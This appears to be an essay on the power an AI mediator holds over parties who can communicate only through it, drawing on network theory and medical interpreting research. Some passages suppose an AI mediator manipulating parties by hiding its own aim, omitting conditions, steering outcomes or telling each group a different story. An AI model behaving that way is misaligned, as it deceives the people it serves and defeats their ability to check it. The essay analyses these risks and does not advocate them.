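# The power of an AI that mediates between people who cannot understand each other

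## When people can reach each other only through a machine

A mediator is a person or system through which other people's communication passes. Interpreters, envoys and go-betweens have long done this work. AI systems now do some of it too. They translate between doctors and patients, summarize what each member of a team has written, and draft terms for people in dispute. The people on either side are the parties. The company, institution or person that configures and runs an AI mediator is its operator.

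When people can communicate only through a mediator, they know only what it tells them about each other, which gives power to the mediator or whoever controls it. Network theorists, historians of interpreting and economists have studied this power, mostly in human mediators. Experiments with AI mediators are few and recent.

The two conditions that matter most are that the parties cannot communicate directly and that they cannot check what the mediator passes on. These are easy to confuse because they often occur together, but either can hold without the other.

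Early modern rulers and merchants often could not speak to each other, but they could still check their translators. According to an essay on the blog of the *Journal of the History of Ideas*, they did this by questioning someone else whom they trusted more because of a common language, faith or past. An interpreter who expects such a test has a reason to translate faithfully.

In the reverse case, people can talk freely with each other but cannot check the source of what the AI posts. *Amplifying Minority Voices* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a chat system for groups whose members share a language and a conversation. A member who disagrees with the majority can write to the system privately, and the system rewords the objection and posts it as its own view. If nobody has written in, the system generates a counterargument itself. This protects the dissenter, as the designers intended,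 but it also leaves the other members unable to tell, however long they discuss an objection, whether it came from a colleague or the system.

When both conditions hold, a mistake can go unnoticed. *Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters* (Feinberg, Lee-Laminack and colleagues, 2026) gives the use of "cyst" in place of "sciatica" as an example of a serious error. A patient who hears a sensible sentence about a cyst has no reason to doubt it, and the physician does not know that the rendering (the version of a message that the mediator delivers) was wrong.

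Sometimes only one side can check the interpreter. In Genesis, Joseph speaks to his brothers through an interpreter, and they do not know that he understands every word they say.

### Ten villages on a river

Suppose ten farming communities live along one river, each with its own language that nobody in the other nine speaks. In dry years there is too little water for everyone, so they negotiate shares, and every message passes through one AI system run by a company. The system stands between the two communities in each of the 45 possible pairs, and network theory has exact measures for this kind of position. A village near the mouth cannot directly ask the village at the headwaters what it meant, and nobody in either place can compare a message with its translation. They can all see how much water arrives, but only after they have agreed on the shares.

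A mediator may bridge gaps other than language. An engineer and an accountant share a language but use some of its words differently. People with different worldviews may agree on what the words mean but disagree about what counts as a reason. For example, one village may regard water as property, while another regards it as something nobody may sell. Hostile parties may understand each other but refuse to meet. The type of gap affects how well the parties can check the mediator's work. Enemies with a common language could catch a false account of what each side said by comparing notes, if they were willing to. A layperson can read a specialist's original report and still be unable to tell whether the mediator's summary is fair.

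The mediator's task matters as much as the gap. Translating, summarising, facilitating and proposing each leave the mediator more discretion than the one before, in that a wider range of outputs would count as doing the job properly. Two good translations of "we will close the sluice on Friday" may differ in tone, but hardly about the sluice or the day. A summariser who reduces a village's two-hour meeting to a page has to leave most of it out, and many different pages would be defensible. A facilitator chooses whom to ask next, what to ask, and when to stop the discussion. A mediator that proposes terms, as the Habermas Machine does when it drafts statements for a group to endorse, may have hundreds of acceptable drafts to choose from.

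Misconduct also becomes harder to define as the machine gains discretion. Anyone who knows both languages can check a translation against the original, but there is no original against which to check a proposed division of the water.

An AI can also contribute to a group's conversation without mediating it. If someone asks a chatbot for text and decides what to pass on, that person still controls what the others read. Communication passes through the AI only when the AI itself restates a member's message, or collects views from several members and shares them with the group. In the classification Lee and colleagues propose, authorship and power shift further in these cases.

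### A mediator for people who could already talk

*Exploring AI-Supported Disciplinary Mediation in Student Project Teams' Text-Based Communication* (Cheng, Chung and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of an AI mediator among people who shared a language. Twelve university students in Taiwan formed four teams of three, in which one student played the technologist, one the business lead and one the designer. Each team had to divide ten points among fixing a product's defects, improving the business pitch and researching users. The script gave each role a different preferred split. The students argued from separate places for 15 minutes on Discord, a chat platform, in a channel that included Spritz, a bot running on a language model.

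From the tenth message on, the model rated the latest ten messages each time a new one arrived. It scored them from 0 to 1 for semantic tension, where members attach different meanings to the same term, and for pragmatic tension, where they understand each other but want different things. When either score reached 0.7, Spritz paused the shared discussion, questioned each member in a private channel and then posted an anonymous synthesis to the group. If both scores reached 0.7, it dealt with meanings before interests. This happened about twice a session.

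The students could speak to one another directly, but they could check only part of the bot's synthesis, because each could compare it with their own private writing but not with their two teammates'.

In a workshop afterwards, the students described Spritz as neutral, a "secretary" or a "moderator". One felt its private questions had sharpened her arguments. Another thought people would concede more willingly if an AI first offered "a bit of emotional value". Asked what they would want from future systems, the students imagined an AI that translated between fields, one that advised on the decision and one that challenged the team's thinking. They thought an AI could stay neutral while translating, but not while advising or challenging, because it bears no responsibility for what follows. One student predicted that deadlocked teammates would dismiss its judgement as "not understanding the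 situation".

Cheng and colleagues see a tension between helping people understand each other and shaping what they decide. An AI's detachment makes it acceptable as a go-between but also deprives its advice of authority. The students probably drew the line between helping people understand each other and shaping their decisions in the wrong place, though. Spritz was already deciding when to interrupt and what to treat as a disagreement. And if gentle wording makes people readier to concede, then even without giving advice, a bot that is gentler with one member than with another affects who gives way.

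This is weak evidence for any broader claim. The researchers analysed what students said in the workshop, not the chats themselves, so the study cannot show whether Spritz changed any team's allocation. They chose the 0.7 threshold without calibrating it. Three of the four "designers" were students of library science, philosophy and political science, which means that much of the gap between disciplines came from the script.

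### One sentence, four explanations

Suppose the village near the river's mouth sends this message: "We can give up a fifth of our water in a dry year if the villages upstream do the same." The village at the headwaters receives "We can give up a fifth of our water in a dry year," without the condition. This is a distortion, a difference in meaning between the message and its rendering, and it could have at least four explanations.

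The missed condition may be a random error. Next time, the system may garble a number or add a condition that nobody stated.

The system may be biased. The village's language marks "if" with a verb ending that was rare in the model's training text, so the system repeatedly drops conditions from the village's messages. These errors consistently make the village seem to have promised more than it did.

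Steering means systematically pushing the parties' beliefs or decisions in one direction, whether or not anyone intends it. The bias becomes steering once the upstream villages start to plan around water that nobody promised them. A system could also translate every sentence correctly and still steer the villages towards a settlement by always delivering offers before complaints. This would be steering even if the company announced it.

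Manipulation is steering that serves someone's aim and works because the parties do not know about it. In this version, the headwater village has paid the company to remove the condition. If the lower village found out, the steering would stop working.

Whenever the machine leaves out the condition, its translation is word for word the same. A visitor who spoke both languages could prove the distortion from a single message, but would need many messages to show bias. Showing steering would require some evidence of what the villages came to believe or do. Evidence of manipulation would probably lie outside the transcripts, in the system's instructions or the company's accounts.

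Translation errors can harm some groups more than others even when the translator favors no one and isn't trying to influence anyone. Feinberg and colleagues compared how Google Translate's voice mode and trained medical interpreters translated 14 passages of physicians' speech from real consultations into six languages. A clinician found medically significant errors in 33.3% of the app's translations and 4.8% of the interpreters'. The app's error rate was 14.3% across Spanish and Vietnamese, but 42.9% across Amharic, Arabic, Burmese and Swahili. The study tested one app on a small set of passages, but if error rates differed as much among the ten villages' languages, some villages would negotiate with far worse information than others.

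Better systems make fewer mistakes, at least in common languages. In *Evaluating LingualAI*, Singh, Jaimes Garcia and colleagues (2026) had bilingual clinicians rate an AI interpreter and certified human interpreters on scripted English–Spanish consultations, without telling them which was which. On a five-point scale, the AI scored 4.70 for preserving meaning and the humans 4.82, close enough to meet the researchers' standard for being no worse. The AI scored much lower on fluency, at 3.72 against 4.86. Greater accuracy prevents many errors but does not prevent manipulation, because a system that can reliably translate "if" can just as reliably omit it.

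### Who holds the power

The operator is the obvious candidate. It chooses the model, writes the instructions and may be able to read everything that passes through.

Sometimes one party to the conversation also operates the interpreter. UTHealth Houston, a university health centre, developed LingualAI for conversations between clinicians and patients, so the clinicians' side would also control the interpreter. Hospital and patient can have opposed interests, for instance over a complaint or a bill, and the patient did not choose the interpreter. Nothing in the study suggests misuse, though, and a hospital has good reason to want its patients to understand their treatment. A party that doesn't operate the system may also gain an advantage, by learning which phrasings it translates most favourably.

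Training may also leave the model with dispositions that nobody chose, such as a habit of softening anger or splitting the difference. Splitting the difference would steer the river negotiation towards whichever villages opened with the most extreme demands, although no person wanted that result. If training had left the model with something like an aim of its own, such as getting agreements signed, and the model hid how it pursued that aim, the word "manipulation" would fit.

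The remedy depends on which of these is at work. A contract can bind an operator, and a party that distrusts the other side's interpreter can bring its own. Neither step does much about a disposition the operator has not noticed, particularly if both sides' interpreters run on the same model.

### Where AI already stands between people

Health care offers the most examples. Clinicians experiment with AI tools because human interpreters are often scarce, slow to arrive or expensive, according to the review *Beyond translation*. KFF Health News' *Lost in Translation* reports that budget cuts by the Trump administration have made the shortage worse for some American providers.

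Large institutions are adopting AI translation cautiously. Monash Health in Melbourne, where 45% of patients speak a language other than English at home, is testing real-time AI translation in ten languages across its hospitals and clinics. *Monash Health trials Heidi AI translation in hospitals* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that professional interpreters will stay, especially for complex or sensitive conversations. In California, the health care foundation CHCF (2026) found that early pilots were mostly limited to low-risk material, such as reminders and pre-visit instructions, with AI supporting human interpreters. Federal and state rules there require access to a qualified human for clinical, legal and consent-related matters.

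Patients at such places still have an alternative, but those at free and volunteer clinics may not. Feinberg and colleagues describe Google Translate as the dominant tool in these clinics, which serve many refugees and immigrants, including some who speak the languages the app handled worst.

Courts and police forces use machine translation or are thinking about it. Ireland's Courts Service spends about €4 million a year on translation and interpreting and is considering AI to save money (Murphy, 2026, *Courts Service considers implementing AI translators in bid to save money*). *The Scariest AI Interpreting and Translation True Stories* (rpstranslations, 2026), a blog post by a professional interpreter, collects cases that went wrong. In one, police arrested a man after software turned a harmless greeting into a threat. In another, a court excluded evidence because a machine had failed to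 convey what an officer was asking. The blogger's livelihood is at stake, and we can't tell from a list of failures how often the software works.

Commercial products that mediate in the fuller sense, by helping to settle the terms, are at an earlier stage. Resolution.inc (2026) announced a platform on December 4, 2026 for disputes between businesses, customers and AI agents.

The same company sometimes supplies both the machine and the human alternative. In October 2026 Equiti, whose Martti service provides human medical interpreters in more than 250 languages, bought the AI interpreting company Lexi AI (Pennic, 2026, *Equiti Acquires Lexi AI*). A hospital that buys both services and loses confidence in the machine can switch to a human interpreter, but it will still be dealing with Equiti.

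## How standing between groups gives power

The company on the river owns no water and commands no police, so any power it has over the ten villages comes from its system's position between them. Sociologists have tried since the 1940s to work out how much power such a position gives. Three of their accounts fit the river, though they can give different answers about the same mediator. Linton Freeman counted the paths that run through a person. Ronald Burt looked at the gaps between a person's contacts. Richard Emerson asked how much each side needs the other and what alternatives it has.

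### Counting the paths

In 1948 Alex Bavelas suggested that people at the centre of a small group's communications would have more influence in it. Decades of experiments then produced confusing and often contradictory results, and researchers never agreed on what being at the centre meant. Freeman (1979), in *Centrality in Social Networks*, started from the one case that nobody disputed, the star, in which one member has a tie to everyone and the others have ties only to that member. The hub has the most direct contacts, is closest to everybody else, and lies between the most pairs of members. Freeman linked lying between pairs to control, because someone on the path between two others can influence a group by "withholding or distorting information in transmission".

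To measure this, Freeman takes each pair of members in turn and finds the shortest paths between them. A member who stands on the only shortest path scores 1 for that pair. If there are two equally short paths, a member who stands on one of them scores a half, on the assumption that the pair is as likely to use either. The total over all pairs is the member's betweenness:

$$C_B(k) = \sum_{i<j} \frac{g_{ij}(k)}{g_{ij}}$$

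Here $g_{ij}$ is the number of shortest paths between members i and j, and $g_{ij}(k)$ is the number of those that run through member k.

In a network of n members, the highest possible score is (n² − 3n + 2)/2, and only the hub of a star reaches it. The river network has eleven members, the ten villages and the mediator, so the maximum is (121 − 33 + 2)/2 = 45. The mediator scores 45, one for every pair of villages, and each village scores 0.

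Suppose a trader speaks the languages of two neighbouring villages and starts carrying messages between them. The two villages now have a second path as short as the one through the machine, and the machine's score among the villages drops from 45 to 44.5. If the message has to go through two people instead, a trader and then a priest, the new path is one step longer than the path through the machine, so it doesn't count. The score stays at 45 even though the two villages can now check what the machine told them, so in that case betweenness overstates the machine's control.

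A count of paths can also understate a mediator's power. The students who worked with the Discord bot Spritz could all write to one another directly, so a bot like that would score 0, even though it can interrupt a discussion and frame the disagreement.

Freeman called betweenness an index of the potential for control, so a mediator that never altered a word would still score 45. Some of the earlier writers he discusses thought that standing between others brought a duty to keep messages moving, or a chance to coordinate the group.

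### What a broker learns and what a broker controls

In network theory, a broker is anyone who connects people or groups that have no direct tie to each other. Burt calls the missing tie a structural hole. The people on either side of a hole may know that the others exist, but they are busy with their own affairs and do not follow what happens on the other side.

Burt argues in *Structural Holes versus Network Closure as Social Capital* that a broker gains both information and control. He compares two managers, James and Robert, who have the same number of contacts. James's contacts all belong to one group, so much of what they tell him is the same. Robert's contacts are spread across three groups, so he gets more information, gets it sooner and hears fewer repeats. Almost half of the indirect connections in their network run through him.

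Robert also decides whether and how to bring his contacts together, which gives him a large say in whose interests the meeting serves. Since they don't discuss him with each other, he can present himself differently to each of them. Burt describes brokers in this position moving "accurate, ambiguous, or distorted information" between their contacts to suit themselves.

The information benefit is distinct from control over the wording. A company that translated every message on the river perfectly would still learn how much water each village thinks it needs and how worried each one is. If it then deleted all its records, it would lose most of the information benefit but keep its control over the wording.

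Burt measures how few such openings a person has with an index that he calls constraint:

$$c_i = \sum_j \Big(p_{ij} + \sum_q p_{iq}\,p_{qj}\Big)^2$$

The term $p_{ij}$ is the share of person i's dealings that goes to contact j. The inner sum adds the share that reaches j indirectly, through other contacts q who also deal with j. Squaring the total gives more weight to concentrated dealings, so constraint is high for people who rely on a single contact or whose contacts are all tied to each other.

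The mediator divides its dealings equally among the ten villages on the river, so each village's share is 0.1. The villages have no ties to each other, so the inner sum is zero, and the mediator's constraint is 10 × 0.1² = 0.1. Each village's only outside contact is the mediator, so the mediator's share of its outside dealings is 1 and the village's constraint is 1² = 1.0.

The inner sum starts to matter if two neighbouring villages learn each other's language and each splits its dealings equally between the other and the mediator. If a village's two contacts had no dealings with each other, its constraint would be 0.5. But the neighbour also has half its dealings with the mediator, so the village has half its dealings with the mediator directly and another quarter through the neighbour. Its constraint therefore falls only to 0.865. A new contact lowers a village's constraint less if that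 contact relies on the same mediator.

The sociologist James Coleman valued networks for the opposite feature, which Burt calls closure. When everyone in a group knows everyone else, nobody can cheat without the others hearing of it and acting on it. Robert has more reach than James, but James is better protected because his contacts know each other and can join him against anyone who exploits one of them. The villages have neither Robert's reach nor James's protection. If the company cheats one village, the other nine will not hear about it unless the company's own system passes on the complaint.

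### Need and alternatives

Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, thought that it made no sense to call someone powerful without adding over whom. The same person can dominate one acquaintance and defer to another, so he treated power as a feature of a relation. A depends on B more, the more A wants something that B can provide, and less, the more easily A can get it elsewhere. The cost of going elsewhere counts too. Emerson then defined A's power over B as the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome, and set it equal to B's dependence on A:

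$$P_{ab} = D_{ba}$$

The ten villages score the same on betweenness and constraint, but they differ a good deal in Emerson's terms. The village at the headwaters takes its water first and can live without an agreement. The village near the mouth cannot, so it needs the talks more and the company has more power over it, even though both villages have a constraint of 1.0. In a very wet year hardly anyone needs the talks, and the company's power shrinks without any change to the network.

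The company also depends on the villages, because it needs their fees. But if each village supplies a tenth of the company's income, the company could manage without any one of the villages that still need it. Emerson called this difference in power a power advantage and derived four ways in which the weaker side can reduce it. The weaker side can want the thing less or find another source. It can make the stronger side want more from the relation, for example by granting it status. Or it can cut off the stronger side's alternatives, usually by forming a coalition with others in the same position.

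The villages depend on the company because they are isolated from each other, and the same isolation makes the dependence hard to end. Ten customers who left together would ruin the company, but they would have to organise the boycott in messages that pass through its system.

Emerson separated these four remedies from what he called cost reduction, in which the weaker side changes its values until the demands stop hurting. A village might come to see the company's fees, or its habit of toning down complaints, as a normal part of negotiating. The fees would bother the village less, but it would depend on the company as much as before and be just as exposed to the next demand.

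His definition fits open demands better than hidden ones. A village can resist a higher fee, but not the removal of an "if" that it never learns about. Dependence explains why villages would stay with a mediator whose price or manner they dislike. Freeman's point about withholding and distorting better explains how the mediator could mislead them, which also depends on whether anyone can check what it says.

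### Keeping people apart or introducing them

Georg Simmel, a founder of sociology, called a broker who profits from a gap between others the *tertius gaudens*, or "the third who benefits." For example, a seller may be able to charge each of two buyers more if they cannot talk to each other. David Obstfeld contrasted this figure with the *tertius iungens*, or "the third who joins," who introduces people or helps them work together.

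*Network Brokerage* (Kwon, Rondi and colleagues, 2020) reviews 170 studies of brokers and recommends a different label, *tertius separans*, for a broker who keeps people apart, since brokers can also benefit from introducing people. Keeping people apart need not be hostile. In one of the paper's examples, smaller banks settle their transactions through the Federal Reserve Bank in a big city, so they have no need to deal with each other directly and mostly don't. Some brokers who introduce people then withdraw, while others remain essential to the relationship they helped to start.

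A machine translator both connects groups and helps keep them apart. It lets two villages talk when they otherwise couldn't, but as long as it works well, neither has much reason to learn the other's language. The better the service, the longer the structural hole between them is likely to last. The company that runs the translator doesn't have to scheme for this to happen, and in that respect it resembles the Federal Reserve Bank more than Simmel's profiteer.

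Kwon and colleagues describe cultural brokers, who interpret one group's knowledge so that another can use it. Once an engineer and an accountant have met, no structural hole separates them, but each may still need someone to explain what the other means. A cultural broker can therefore keep its influence after the parties start talking, because they depend on it for understanding rather than contact.

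Kwon and colleagues found far fewer studies of what brokers do than of their position in a network. One exception is *How Do Brokers Broker?* (2016), in which Quintane and Carnabuci followed emails among the employees of a medium-sized organization whose work depended on specialist knowledge. The data covered eight months and 75,308 emails, according to the paper's *Online Supplement*. Quintane and Carnabuci used constraint to identify the brokers, then inferred what the brokers did from a statistical model of who wrote to whom and in what order. They counted contacts within the past week as short-term, and all contacts since the start of the data towards long-term ties.

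The brokers were more likely than other employees to pass information along themselves when dealing with people outside their long-term circle, and more likely to help the two sides exchange information directly when dealing with long-term contacts. A second set of data gave similar results.

The evidence that brokers separate people is stronger than the evidence that they join them. In one version of the model, the coefficient for brokers' tendency to join people was −0.144 in short-term contacts and 0.025 in long-term ones. When the researchers modelled only the long-term contacts, the long-term coefficient fell to 0.007, too small to distinguish from zero. They attributed the difference to the simpler model mixing the two kinds of contact.

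They also left out emails with more than one recipient, but got much the same results when they included emails with up to four. This check matters because people often introduce two colleagues by writing to both at once.

The same kind of position was associated with separating people in some relationships and joining them in others, so a diagram of the network could not have revealed a broker's intentions. The model used the order of emails, not their content, so it cannot show whether brokers who stood in the middle passed information on faithfully.

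### Does the position pay, and is control the reason?

Much of the evidence that brokers do well comes from companies. Burt (2004), in *Structural Holes and Good Ideas*, studied 673 managers who ran the supply chain of a large American electronics company in 2001. He asked each of them for one idea to improve it and for the names of the people they discussed such things with. Two senior managers then rated the 455 ideas he received, without seeing who had written them.

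The company had many structural holes. Its 89 most senior supply-chain people had 514 connections among them, and only 15 ran directly between business units. Most of the rest were within a unit or with headquarters. When Burt removed the headquarters managers from the network, the average distance between the remaining people rose from 3.2 steps to 5.2. Headquarters had roughly the same position as the mediator on the river, although the units had a few other routes to each other.

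Judges gave higher ratings to ideas from managers whose contacts spanned several groups. Burt's constraint scores go up to 100 here, while those in the river example go up to 1.

| Manager's constraint | Average rating of ideas | Ideas that both judges dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| 11–45 | 2.4 | 14% |
| 46–71 | 1.7 | 37% |
| 72–100 | 1.5 | 43% |

Their careers went better too. After allowing for age, Burt estimated that a manager with a constraint of 10 had a 68% chance of a promotion or an above-average raise, compared with 28% for one with a constraint of 100. The link with salary appeared mainly in the higher ranks, and Burt found none among the most junior managers.

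This is good evidence that brokers prosper, but little evidence of control. Judges who reward ideas are rewarding what people learned in other groups, which is the information benefit. The data do not show that the successful managers misled people or kept them apart. Cause and effect could also run the other way, if able people attract contacts from across the company. Burt writes that the link between brokerage and success "cannot be causal", because networks do not act and only provide a setting in which people do.

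Because the judges might tire, Burt put senior managers' ideas at the top of the list, which makes the effects of rank and fatigue on the ratings hard to separate. He allowed for both in his statistical models, and the link between constraint and the value of ideas remained.

A more basic objection is that constraint may not measure structural holes. *Reassessing Constraint's Meaning* describes a test on 84,080 simulated networks of 5 to 400 members. The researchers split each member's constraint into parts and found that differences in constraint came almost entirely from how many contacts members had and how evenly they divided their dealings. Ties among the contacts, which Burt's theory is about, added almost nothing on balance. The researchers then repeated two published studies, one of American industries and one of investment banks. In those data, constraint had correlations of 0.94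 and 0.99 with measures of concentration that ignore ties among contacts.

The constraint index can give nearly the same score to an indispensable mediator and one that nobody needs. A mediator that is the only channel between three villages has a constraint of 3 × (1/3)², or 0.33. A mediator that serves ten villages has a constraint of 0.36 if the villages all talk freely to one another and everyone divides their dealings equally, even though the villages could easily do without it. Betweenness distinguishes the two, since the first mediator stands between all 3 pairs of villages and the second between none of the 45.

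The researchers take no position on whether Burt's theory is true, but their results suggest that many studies that seemed to confirm it, perhaps including the one of the electronics managers, found only that it helps to deal with many people and not rely too heavily on any one of them. This criticism doesn't apply to a village's score of 1.0, which means only that the village has a single contact and so, in Emerson's terms, no alternative.

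Experiments avoid the problem of able people drifting into good positions, because the experimenter assigns the positions. In *Trading in Networks* (Choi, Galeotti and Goyal, 2014), a good of known value has to travel from a source to a destination through intermediaries. Each intermediary sets a price without knowing the others' prices. The good takes the cheapest route, provided the total price does not exceed its value, and only intermediaries on that route get paid. An intermediary who lies on every possible route is called "critical". The paper's everyday example is Eurostar, since a rail traveller from London to Paris can choose among taxis and buses at either end but has only one train company in between.

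The game has many equilibria, meaning sets of prices that no intermediary would want to change alone. The intermediaries take the whole surplus in some equilibria and none of it in others, so theory alone does not determine who gets the money. When people played the game for money, the critical intermediaries set high prices and took most of the surplus. A lone critical intermediary took practically all of it. Two critical intermediaries on the same route split it equally, which suggests that a second mediator does not help the villages if every message has to pass through both.

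This is the closest laboratory evidence to the river case, and it supports the idea that being unavoidable is an advantage. But the source and the destination in the model accept any price up to the good's full value. The villages could refuse a deal that gave nearly all the benefit to the company, and people often do refuse offers they find insulting. The experiment also studied only the prices that unavoidable intermediaries charge, so it doesn't show whether they would lie as well.

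The effect may be limited to positions that others cannot avoid. *Trading in Complex Networks* reports price experiments with people in large, complicated networks, where a trader's location had little effect on prices. Large networks usually offer many ways around any one member, whereas the river with its ten villages offers none.

Even a central position can be weak. Bonacich points out in *Power and Centrality* that research on exchange networks contradicts the common assumption that centrality produces power. In a row of five traders, Ann, Ben, Cat, Dan and Eve, each can trade only with a neighbour and make only one deal a day. Cat, in the middle, has the highest betweenness, at 4, while Ben and Dan each have 3. But Ben can always trade with Ann, and Dan with Eve, because Ann and Eve have nobody else. To get a deal, Cat has to offer Ben or Dan better terms than Ann or Eve would. Ben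 and Dan are in the strong positions, as Emerson's rule predicts, because each has a partner with no alternative. The river mediator is much better placed than Cat because all of its partners, like Ann, have no alternative.

Emerson later studied exchange with Karen Cook, and much of the research in this line looked only at negotiated deals with binding terms. But people also give each other things without agreeing on terms in advance. *Power in negotiated and reciprocal exchange* describes a laboratory experiment that tested whether people use a strong position less in this kind of exchange. The results supported the researchers' reasoning but only some of their specific predictions. A mediator's advantage may therefore depend partly on whether the parties negotiate a contract with it or have a looser, continuing relationship with it.

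### When the broker is a machine

Everything so far comes from research on people and organisations. Kwon and colleagues deliberately left non-human networks out of their review. Several assumptions that are harmless for human brokers fail for an AI mediator, and not all of these failures favour it.

Burt's shares stand for how a person divides limited time and energy, and an hour that Robert spends with one group is an hour lost to another. An AI system can work for all 45 pairs at once, so its constraint of 0.1 is a poor measure of where its effort goes. For the operator, shares of income are probably a better guide. If one village paid half of the company's fees and the other nine shared the rest equally, the operator's constraint would be 0.28, and that village would have power over the company that the others lacked. A village worried about favouritism therefore has reason to find out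 who pays the company.

The machine's capacity to attend every meeting also removes one source of power. If a single human go-between served all the villages along the river, the villages would have to compete for that person's time, and the go-between could sell it to the highest bidder. With the machine, no village needs to outbid another. The company could still ration access or raise the price, but it would have to do so on purpose, and the villages would notice.

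But the same capacity also concentrates power that many people used to share. Suppose 45 human interpreters worked on the river, one for each pair of villages. Each would know only a fraction of the negotiation. Each village would deal with nine interpreters, so its constraint would be 9 × (1/9)², or 0.11, instead of 1.0.

If 45 separate sessions of one AI model replace the interpreters, the numbers stay the same on paper, but whether the villages are better off depends on what the sessions share. If no records pass between them, the company gains little information. It can still have significant control, because sessions with the same training and instructions will tend to make the same mistakes and push in the same direction, while 45 interpreters with different habits would at least err in different ways. For questions of control, it makes more sense to count all the sessions as one mediator.

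Another difference is that human brokers get tired. ESMT Berlin's *Being a broker at work leads to burnout and abuse* (2023) summarises research by Eric Quintane and colleagues on employees who keep communication going between co-workers who do not talk directly. These employees were more likely to burn out and to treat their colleagues abusively. Quintane advises giving them regular breaks from the role, according to Workplace Insight's *People who act as a go-between for colleagues more prone to abuse*. A person who had to sustain all 45 relationships alone would probably welcome a few villages learning each other's languages.

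An AI system feels no such strain, so a separation that would wear a person out can go on indefinitely. The parties also benefit, because the mediator doesn't get tired and irritable with them. A system with access to every transcript can also tell each group a different story more consistently than a person, who would have to remember what each group had been told. If an outsider obtained those transcripts, though, they would be strong evidence of the deception.

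Simmel's third party stands between the groups and also collects the gains. The largest change with an AI mediator is that different parties can fill these two roles. The system mediates but may have no interests of its own, while the company that runs it wants revenue and possibly more. In Emerson's terms, the relation to examine is the one between each village and the company.

Some of the pressures that keep human brokers honest are weaker for an AI mediator. A human broker often belongs to one or both of the groups. Kwon and colleagues describe the sociologist David Krackhardt's account of people who are full members of two close-knit circles and the only link between them. Such brokers feel watched from both sides and have little room to play one off against the other. The river's mediator belongs to no village and has no friends to lose in any of them. Emerson's remedy of granting status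 might work on the company's directors, who may care about their reputation along the river, but it gives the villages no hold over the software.

A mediator with no stake of its own can still cause harm. A careless system in Freeman's position on the path can distort messages as much as a greedy person can. But a system with no aims will not look for chances to exploit the villages, which is an advantage over Simmel's broker. Whether the villages benefit from this depends on the company's interests, which depend largely on how the villages pay. A company that charges by the message loses income whenever a dispute ends or two villages learn to talk to each other. Under a flat yearly fee, it would want disputes to be short but would still have no reason to pay for language lessons.

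## What human interpreters have done with the same position

Human interpreters have often been the only channel between two people, much like the machine on the river. Researchers have recorded interpreters in hospitals and compared what each side said with what the other side heard. An interpreter in a clinic seldom gains anything by misleading a patient, so greed explains little of what the recordings contain.

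### Keeping the patient on track

Davidson (2000), in *The interpreter as institutional gatekeeper*, argued that hospital interpreters take an active part in diagnosis because they help decide which of a patient's remarks are relevant. The research compared ten visits to a Californian hospital in which doctor and patient both spoke English with ten in which a staff interpreter worked between English and Spanish (Pöchhacker, *Research and methodology in healthcare interpreting*). Davidson found that the interpreters edited or dropped what patients said to keep the interview moving, and answered some of the patients' questions themselves without the doctor necessarily knowing.

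Suppose a patient asks whether wine is safe with a new pill, and the interpreter, who has heard doctors answer this many times, says no. The answer may be right, but the doctor never learns that the patient drinks.

Social scientists use "gatekeeper" for someone who controls other people's access to what they need. *Gatekeeping Practices in Interpreted Social Service Encounters* (Pöllabauer, 2012) traces the idea to the psychologist Kurt Lewin, who studied how housewives decided which food reached the family table. Doctors and officials are already gatekeepers because they can grant or withhold a service. Cecilia Wadensjö, who recorded interpreters in Swedish clinics and police interviews, pointed out that an interpreter is a second gatekeeper. A patient in the hospital Davidson studied had to get a complaint past the interpreter before the doctor could judge it.

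The interpreters tended to favour the hospital, even though the patients had no other way to be heard. Emerson's account of dependence suggests why. The hospital paid the interpreters and could replace them, while a patient had nothing to offer them and would soon be gone. Davidson quotes the head of interpreting services at a major American hospital, who called interpreters "the most powerful people in a medical conversation". They did have much control over the conversation, but seem to have used it mostly for their employer's purposes.

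Bolden (2000), in *Toward understanding practices of medical interpreting*, shows how an interpreter can take over a medical interview turn by turn. The interpreter in Bolden's recordings, who was on the staff of a hospital in the American Midwest, put the doctor's question into Russian and listened to the patient's answer. A "translating machine" would then have translated that answer, but he first asked one or more questions of his own and then gave the doctor a summary in English. As a result, the doctor and the patient were each having a separate conversation with him.

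The interpreter asked sensible questions. Both patients had chest pain, and he pursued what a doctor would want to know about it. He was less interested in what the patients said about their worries and their lives, and sometimes left it out. Nobody had asked him to summarise, but he had begun to, which gave him more discretion over what to pass on. Bolden analysed only two consultations, both with this interpreter, so they show how such a takeover works but not how often it happens.

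There is some indirect evidence that interpreters commonly do part of the interviewing themselves. Fagan and colleagues (2003) timed visits to an outpatient clinic in Rhode Island. Doctors spent about 28 minutes with a patient who needed no interpreter, and four to eight minutes more with one who used a telephone interpreter or brought someone to interpret. Visits with the hospital's own interpreters took no longer than visits without one, even though a full translation means saying everything twice. Pöchhacker suggests that hospital interpreters save time by taking over some of the doctor's questioning. That is plausible, but the study had no data on what people said in these visits or how ill the patients were.

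The pattern also appears outside American hospitals. Launer (1978) analysed recordings of 30 patients at a Nigerian clinic and found that the orderlies who interpreted tended to run much of the consultation themselves. Lang (1975) taped orderlies interpreting in Papua New Guinea and attributed some of their additions and omissions to carelessness or difficult language, but others to "wilful distortion", often because the orderly was also the doctor's co-worker.

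Doctors may not notice an interpreter's errors. Ebden and colleagues (1988) filmed four consultations in which relatives interpreted for patients who spoke Gujarati. By the researchers' count, the relatives mistranslated or left out between a quarter and a half of the doctor's questions. The doctors thought the interviews "reasonably normal". Pöchhacker objects that the researchers never explained how they told a mistranslation from a fair paraphrase, so the true share may be lower. Still, Ebden and colleagues judged all four interviews to be badly misleading.

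Trained interpreters don't always behave like this. Bolden describes a comparison by Athorp and Downing (1996), in which a bilingual nurse who interpreted tended to take on the role of caregiver, and patients raised fewer matters of their own. With a professional interpreter, doctor and patient took turns much as they would have in a shared language. Davidson's interpreters were also professionals, so professional status alone doesn't guarantee this kind of exchange.

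### What a count of errors can show

Many medical researchers have treated interpreting as a problem of accuracy. Flores and colleagues (2003) analysed 13 recorded visits to a children's clinic. The interpreter was either a paid member of the hospital's staff or whoever was available, including an 11-year-old sibling. They found 396 errors, about 31 per visit, and just over half were omissions. They judged that 63% of the errors could have affected the child's care.

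In a later study, researchers recorded 57 visits to the two largest children's emergency departments in Massachusetts and counted 1,884 errors, of which 18% had potential clinical consequences. That share was 12% with professional interpreters, 22% with untrained, ad hoc interpreters and 20% with no interpreter, so by this measure using an untrained interpreter was no better than having none.

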